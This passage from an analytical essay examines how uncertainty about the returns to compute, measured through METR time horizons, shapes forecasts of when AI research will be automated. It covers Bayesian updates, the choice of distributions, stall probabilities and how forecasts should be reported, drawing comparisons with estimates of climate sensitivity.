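The distance is now multiplied by the uncertain quantity 1/*v*, so an error of a given size moves the date equally far in either direction. Kwa assumes that *f*₀ was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026. At the midpoint, 0.375, the bracket is 5.1. Effective compute was growing 13-fold a year, or 2.56 in natural logarithms. If that rate continued, 99% automation would take 3.0 years with 1/*v* at 1.5, 5.7 years at the midpoint of 2.85, and 8.4 years at 4.2. These rough estimates give dates from the start of 2029 to spring 2034. The median in Kwa's full simulation is in 2032.

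Kwa gives all the parameters triangular distributions with fixed limits. The upper limit of 4.2 on 1/*v* means that *v* can't be below 0.24, which rules out returns near zero and a heavy tail of late dates. This results from the limit rather than the triangular shape, since a triangular distribution for *v* that started at zero would allow very late dates.

If *v* were instead normally distributed, with a 5% chance of falling below Kwa's range and a 5% chance of falling above it, the 99th percentile of 1/*v* would be 6.7. At that value, the target would take 13 years to reach even if growth never slowed. In Kwa's model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and its annual growth then falls from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. Most of Kwa's simulations reach 99% before growth has slowed very much, but simulations with a much lower *v* would still be below 99% when it had slowed further.

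In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, 1/*v* and β delay the date most, while the other parameters have modest effects. Slow automation pushes the median past 2036 only if 1/*v* is above 3.6, which has a probability of about 10% if the parameter's triangular distribution is symmetric. Setting β at 0.9, near the top of its range, still gives 2034. Kwa concludes that dates after 2036 require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to research, a combination that is rare because the model draws the two parameters independently. Every simulation uses the same path for compute growth, so uncertainty about that growth doesn't widen the range of forecast dates.

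### The dispute over confidence

Lifland thought the model was implausibly confident that 99% automation would arrive before 2040. Kwa agreed that a considered forecast should be more uncertain than the model, but thought it wrong to widen the model's ranges artificially to match. In Kwa's view, the two differ because the model leaves things out, such as a possible end to progress from new training methods.

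Kwa and Lifland also disagreed about the evidence. Kwa wants to replace time horizon with *uplift*, the factor by which AI increases researchers' output, because it is closer to what the forecast is about. If AI systems could do at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, automation is already rising steeply. Kwa calculated that, at that pace, AI systems would automate 95% of AI research at a time horizon of 14 years, compared with Lifland's 125 years. Lifland doubted that measurements of uplift were good enough to narrow the range, or that automation follows the assumed curve.

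Kwa's estimates support Lifland's doubt. Kwa's range for January 2026 is 25% to 50%. If the share a year earlier was exactly 20%, the log-odds of automation (the left side of the second equation) rose by between 0.29 and 1.39 during 2025. Reaching 95% would then take 14 years at the slowest rate or 2.1 years at the fastest. The forecast again depends on dividing by a poorly measured slope, and changing the capability measure doesn't remove that problem.

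Better measurements would help, and some are now available. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In July, Kwa (2026) used this figure to argue that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. With central values, Kwa's model implies an uplift of about 1.9 by then, so progress may be slightly ahead of the model. But the argument depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

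The AI Futures team has since moved towards Kwa's position. Later in 2026 it added uplift and company revenue as ways to set the compute requirement, and it now gives uplift the most weight. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coders twice as productive, that the gain above 1 was doubling every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to making them 20 times as productive. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, compared with about 18 in Lifland's earlier forecast. With so few doublings, the difficulty growth factor has much less effect on the forecast. Values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 put the automated coder 18, 21 and 25 months away.

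Halstead still thought the updated model was too confident. With Halstead's parameters, it gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. Halstead lowered these to 60% and 80%, roughly doubling the probability that an automated coder arrives after 2034.

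## Are the very late dates real, and how should they be reported?

Halstead deliberately moved probability to later dates. A forecaster who gives the returns a normal or uniform distribution also does this, often unintentionally, because both distributions can include returns close to zero. A normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 implies a 2.3% chance that more compute doesn't help at all. Probably few forecasters believe this, since AI systems have improved steadily for years as developers used more compute.

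### What a year of progress rules out

Part of the problem is that people misread standard errors. A standard error of 0.25 describes how far estimates tend to fall from the true returns. It gives a probability distribution for the true returns only if the forecaster considered every value equally likely beforehand. Annan and Hargreaves (2020), in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, illustrate the mistake with a stopwatch that has an error of 0.25 seconds. Somebody drops a stone from head height and a colleague times the fall at 0.6 seconds. If we treat the error as a distribution for the true time, there is a 16% chance that the person is less than 60 centimetres tall. We can rule that out because we know how tall adults are, and what we know about past progress should let us largely rule out returns near zero.

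Bayes' rule combines the two kinds of information. In the running example, the prior for *k* is uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose METR measured the time horizon a year ago and again today and found that it had doubled twice, which leaves the target 8 doublings away. According to a March 2026 analysis by METR, the 95% interval for a single horizon often extends a factor of 2 in both directions. A factor of 2 is one doubling, so the standard deviation is about 0.51 doublings. If the two measurement errors are independent, the measured gain has a standard error of 0.51 × √2, or 0.72 doublings. Compute doubled four times during the year, so the estimate of *k* is 2/4 = 0.5, with a standard error of 0.72/4 = 0.18.

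The rule multiplies the initial probability of each value of *k* by how likely that value makes the observation. If *k* were zero, a measured gain of two doublings would be 2.8 standard deviations from the true value, and about 47 times less likely than if *k* were 0.5. The updated distribution for *k* is normal, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.18, cut off at 0 and 1. The last column of the table assumes a second year at the same pace.

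| | Before any data | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile date, years | 40 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| 99th percentile date, years | 200 | 20.5 | 6.9 |
| Chance of more than 20 years | 10% | 1.0% | 1 in 230,000 |
| Chance of more than 100 years | 2% | 0.11% | 1 in 30 million |

One year of data removes about 95% of the chance that the target is more than a century away. Two years remove nearly all of it, because the same measurement error is spread over twice as much progress. (The mean date is still infinite.)

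The real evidence covers more than two years. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at between 107 and 161 days, which implies returns of 0.57 to 0.85 if effective compute doubles four times a year. Treating the errors in the two horizons as independent is probably also too pessimistic. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but such an error would largely cancel out of the gain between them.

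An error that affects only the newest models is more serious. METR's March analysis suggests that noise in the task lengths inflated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, and that correcting for it might lower that horizon by 25 to 40%, while most earlier models would hardly change. A 30% reduction is about half a doubling. In the running example, the gain would be 1.5 doublings instead of 2, the returns would be 0.375, and the target would be 8.5 doublings away instead of 8. Models would reach it in 5.7 years, which is more than a year and a half later than before but still far less than a century away.

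### Past returns and future returns

The update shows that returns were not close to zero last year. But the forecast depends on returns over the next several years, and treating them as the same as last year's assumes that returns are constant.

Climate scientists have the same problem when they estimate *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It equals the heating effect of the extra gas divided by a feedback parameter. Like *k*, this parameter is an uncertain denominator, and values near zero imply very high warming. Marvel and Webb (2024), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth’s climate sensitivity*, point out that past climates are a reliable guide to the future only in a model where the feedback never changes. They add a second parameter that lets it change with temperature. If they assume nothing about that parameter, they can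 learn little about future warming from evidence from the last ice age. That evidence becomes informative again once they use published research to limit how much the feedback could have changed.

AI forecasters have much less to go on, since no physical theory predicts the returns to compute. The pace of progress has also changed noticeably within a few years. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Progress sped up each time, but slowdowns of that size would matter a great deal. If the running example's horizon doubled twice in the first year, and the pace then fell each year by the same factor as it rose between 2024 and 2025, the total gain would never exceed 7.4 doublings, short of the 8 needed to reach the target.

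We can add such changes to the Bayesian update by assuming that future returns equal past returns plus a change with mean zero and standard deviation 0.15. After two years of data, the standard deviation for future returns is √(0.09² + 0.15²), or 0.175, about the same as after one year without the change. More data can't reduce this standard deviation below 0.15, so the 95th percentile can never fall below 7.9 years.

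There are also specific reasons to expect returns to fall. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. That hasn't obviously happened yet. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially on METR's new, longer tasks, but that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where nobody can quickly check the answer, so returns measured on checkable tasks may overstate the returns for a target that also requires judgement.

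Running out of training data could have a similar effect, and a trend gives little warning of a ceiling. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the S-shaped curve fits past results as well as the others, but it almost never reaches even a one-month horizon. The straight line reaches that horizon in September 2028. METR doesn't use S-shaped curves because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because small differences in early data can move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. That is a good reason not to forecast with such a curve, but it doesn't make a ceiling unlikely.

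### Putting a number on a stall

A forecaster can give these possibilities a separate probability. Suppose there is a 5% chance that returns fall permanently to zero before the target is reached, and that otherwise *k* has the distribution from the one-year update. The median wait rises only from 4.0 to 4.1 years, and the 90th percentile from 7.4 to 9.4 years. But the chance of waiting more than a century rises from 0.11% to 5.1%, which is higher than the 2% under the original uniform distribution.

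So the forecast again has a late tail, but for a different reason. The uniform distribution's 2% depends on how much probability a curve chosen for convenience puts on returns below 0.02. The 5% is a judgement about a possible event, and a reader who thinks it should be 1% or 20% can change it.

Past progress tells us little about the annual chance of a stall. The probability of seven years without a stall is 93% if that chance is 1%, and 48% if it is 10%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one. Over the next four years, those rates would mean a 4% or a 34% chance of a stall. A forecaster has to choose between them mainly by considering what developers might do next.

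Kwa does consider this in a February note for METR. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. A wall would mean that growth in compute and labour slows around 2030, nobody makes an architectural breakthrough, and developers find nothing new that is worth spending resources on. Developers have already scaled pretraining, two kinds of reinforcement learning and inference, and Kwa thinks one or two more ways to scale could be enough to keep progress going. This is a plausible argument that a wall is fairly unlikely, but Kwa doesn't give a probability, so readers can't work out the chance of a date after 2036.

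### Returns, their reciprocal or the doubling time?

A forecaster still needs a distribution to represent ordinary uncertainty about returns, and the result depends on which quantity the distribution describes. Suppose we know only that *k* lies between 0.1 and 1, so the date is between 2 and 20 years away. Treating all values as equally likely is not neutral, because the forecaster must still choose whether to do this for *k*, the date or some other quantity.

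| Flat distribution on | Median date, years | 95th percentile date, years | Chance of more than 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* | 3.6 | 13.8 | 11% |
| Logarithm of *k* | 6.3 | 17.8 | 30% |
| 1/*k*, or the doubling time | 11.0 | 19.1 | 56% |

Dividing by *k* stretches the low end of the range more than the high end. Returns between 0.9 and 1.0 correspond to dates between 2.0 and 2.2 years away, while returns between 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to dates between 10 and 20 years away. A flat distribution on *k* gives these two bands the same probability. A flat distribution on 1/*k* makes the second band 45 times as likely as the first, because it covers 45 times as many years.

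Each choice therefore affects how likely slow progress is. If the distribution is flat on *k*, slow progress is unlikely because it occupies a small part of the range. If it is flat on the logarithm of *k*, returns between 0.1 and 0.2 are as likely as returns between 0.4 and 0.8. If it is flat on the horizon's doubling time, a doubling time of 29 to 30 months is as likely as one of 3 to 4 months, which is hard to defend given METR's data.

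Real evidence reduces these differences but doesn't always remove them. Using the same record of recent warming, Annan and Hargreaves get a 5th-to-95th percentile range for climate sensitivity of 1.0 to 3.1 °C if they start with a flat distribution on the feedback, and 1.2 to 6.3 °C if they start with a flat distribution on the sensitivity. They reject the idea that either flat distribution represents ignorance. They also try a half-Cauchy distribution, which gives 1.1 to 5.0 °C. The reciprocal of a half-Cauchy variable is also half-Cauchy, so both quantities keep their long tails.

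Bell-shaped distributions also include impossible cases. A normal distribution on the doubling time gives a symmetric spread of dates, with no heavy tail at the late end, much as Kwa's distribution on a reciprocal does. But if the doubling time has a mean of 6 months and a standard deviation of 3 months, there is a 2.3% chance that it is zero or negative, so the impossible cases now involve infinitely fast progress instead of infinitely slow progress.

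A lognormal distribution avoids this. Taking the reciprocal of *k* only changes the sign of its logarithm, so if *k* is lognormal, then so are 1/*k* and the doubling time, with the same log standard deviation. This makes it a sensible default for ordinary error. It gives almost no probability to returns near zero, so it needs a separate probability of a stall. (A forecaster who puts the distribution directly on the doubling time should also remember that it already includes error in compute growth, and shouldn't add that error again.)

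### What a cut-off hides

Setting a minimum for *k* also removes the extreme dates. With a uniform distribution, the mean date then becomes finite, but it depends on the minimum.

| Minimum *k* | Median date, years | 95th percentile date, years | Mean date, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 13.8 | 5.1 |
| 0.01 | 4.0 | 33.6 | 9.3 |
| 0.001 | 4.0 | 39.3 | 13.8 |
| 0.0001 | 4.0 | 39.9 | 18.4 |

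Below 0.01, each tenfold reduction in the minimum for *k* adds about 4.6 years to the mean and almost nothing to the median. No evidence could distinguish returns of 0.001 from returns of 0.0001, so the mean date largely reflects the choice of minimum. After the one-year update, the same reduction adds only about 0.2 years to the mean. If the distribution is flat on the logarithm of *k*, the median also depends on the minimum, rising from 6 years with a minimum of 0.1 to 20 years with 0.01 and 63 years with 0.001.

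Climate researchers often cap a flat distribution for climate sensitivity at 10 °C. Annan and Hargreaves use the same cap for comparison but consider it hard to justify. The cap conceals a problem with the flat distribution, because the estimates would increase indefinitely without a cap.

A simulation's end year is also a cut-off. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of results from an older model of AI and the economy run with Tom Davidson's parameter values, handles this well by listing the percentiles for each milestone and separately giving an 89% probability that the economy is fully automated before 2100. If a forecaster discarded the other 11% of runs, the reported median would be the 45th percentile of all runs, and the reported 90th percentile would be the 80th.

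### Which measurement would help most?

If the errors are independent, splitting the variance of the log date shows how much each one contributes. The table uses the log standard deviations from earlier, 0.25 for compute growth and 0.35 for returns. It splits the uncertainty in returns into the 22% spread between model families and a remainder for changes in returns since those families, including future changes. For the distance to the target, it assumes errors of 0.51 doublings in today's level and 1.5 doublings in the target level. With all of these uncertain, the 90% range is 1.8 to 8.7 years.

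| Source of uncertainty | Log standard deviation | Share of variance | 90% range without it, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 0.06 | 2% | 1.8 to 8.7 |
| Where the target lies | 0.19 | 16% | 2.0 to 8.2 |
| Compute growth | 0.25 | 28% | 2.1 to 7.8 |
| Returns in past model families | 0.22 | 22% | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Change in returns | 0.27 | 33% | 2.1 to 7.6 |

Uncertainty about returns accounts for 55% of the variance, and knowing the returns exactly would narrow the range to 2.4–6.8 years. More work on Llama and Qwen could remove at most 22% of the variance. Measuring a new family of reasoning models, trained at several sizes with current methods, would help most because it would also show how much returns have changed since 2024. Developers could do this more easily than outsiders. Measuring today's best model more accurately would barely help with a target this far away.

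These shares depend on the assumptions. If the errors in compute growth and returns have a correlation of 0.6, the total variance is larger, and about a third of it comes from their covariance, which can't be assigned to either one. The calculation also has to leave out stalls, because a stall means an infinite wait, and the logarithm of an infinite wait is infinite.

### How to report the forecast

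A forecast should give percentiles, because the mean may depend mostly on returns that nobody can measure. It should also give the probability that the target hasn't been reached by a stated year. That probability includes the cases where the target is never reached, and readers can compare it between forecasts whose tails have different shapes. Any probability of a stall should be reported separately, with the reasons for it.

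The assumptions about compute and correlation are as important as the percentiles. The table shows what a report of the running example might include. Every row includes a 5% chance of a stall. The first row uses the distribution from the one-year update, and the second uses a lognormal with the same median and a log standard deviation of 0.35.

| Assumptions | 10th percentile, years | Median, years | 90th percentile, years | Chance of no arrival within 20 years |
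|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal *k*, steady compute growth | 2.8 | 4.1 | 9.4 | 6% |
| Lognormal *k*, steady compute growth | 2.6 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 5% |
| Lognormal *k*, uncertain compute growth, no correlation | 2.3 | 4.1 | 8.0 | 5% |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.6 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 9.6 | 5% |
| Normal *k*, compute slows after three years | 2.8 | 5.9 | 20.1 | 10% |

The first two rows show why it is worth repeating the calculation with another distribution. The median doesn't change, but the 90th percentile moves by more than two years, so its exact value isn't very reliable. The chance of no arrival within 20 years changes little in the first four rows because it comes mostly from the stated chance of a stall. It doubles if compute growth slows, so a forecast that gives this chance without the compute path leaves out a main reason for it.

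The report should also state which period was used to estimate progress. Starting from a five-hour horizon, Cotra calculated the horizon that trends from different periods would have implied for the end of 2026. The trend from 2019 to 2025 gives about 16 hours, the trend since 2024 gives 43, and the trend for 2025 alone gives 54. In hindsight, Cotra thought the previous year would have been a better guide than the previous seven.
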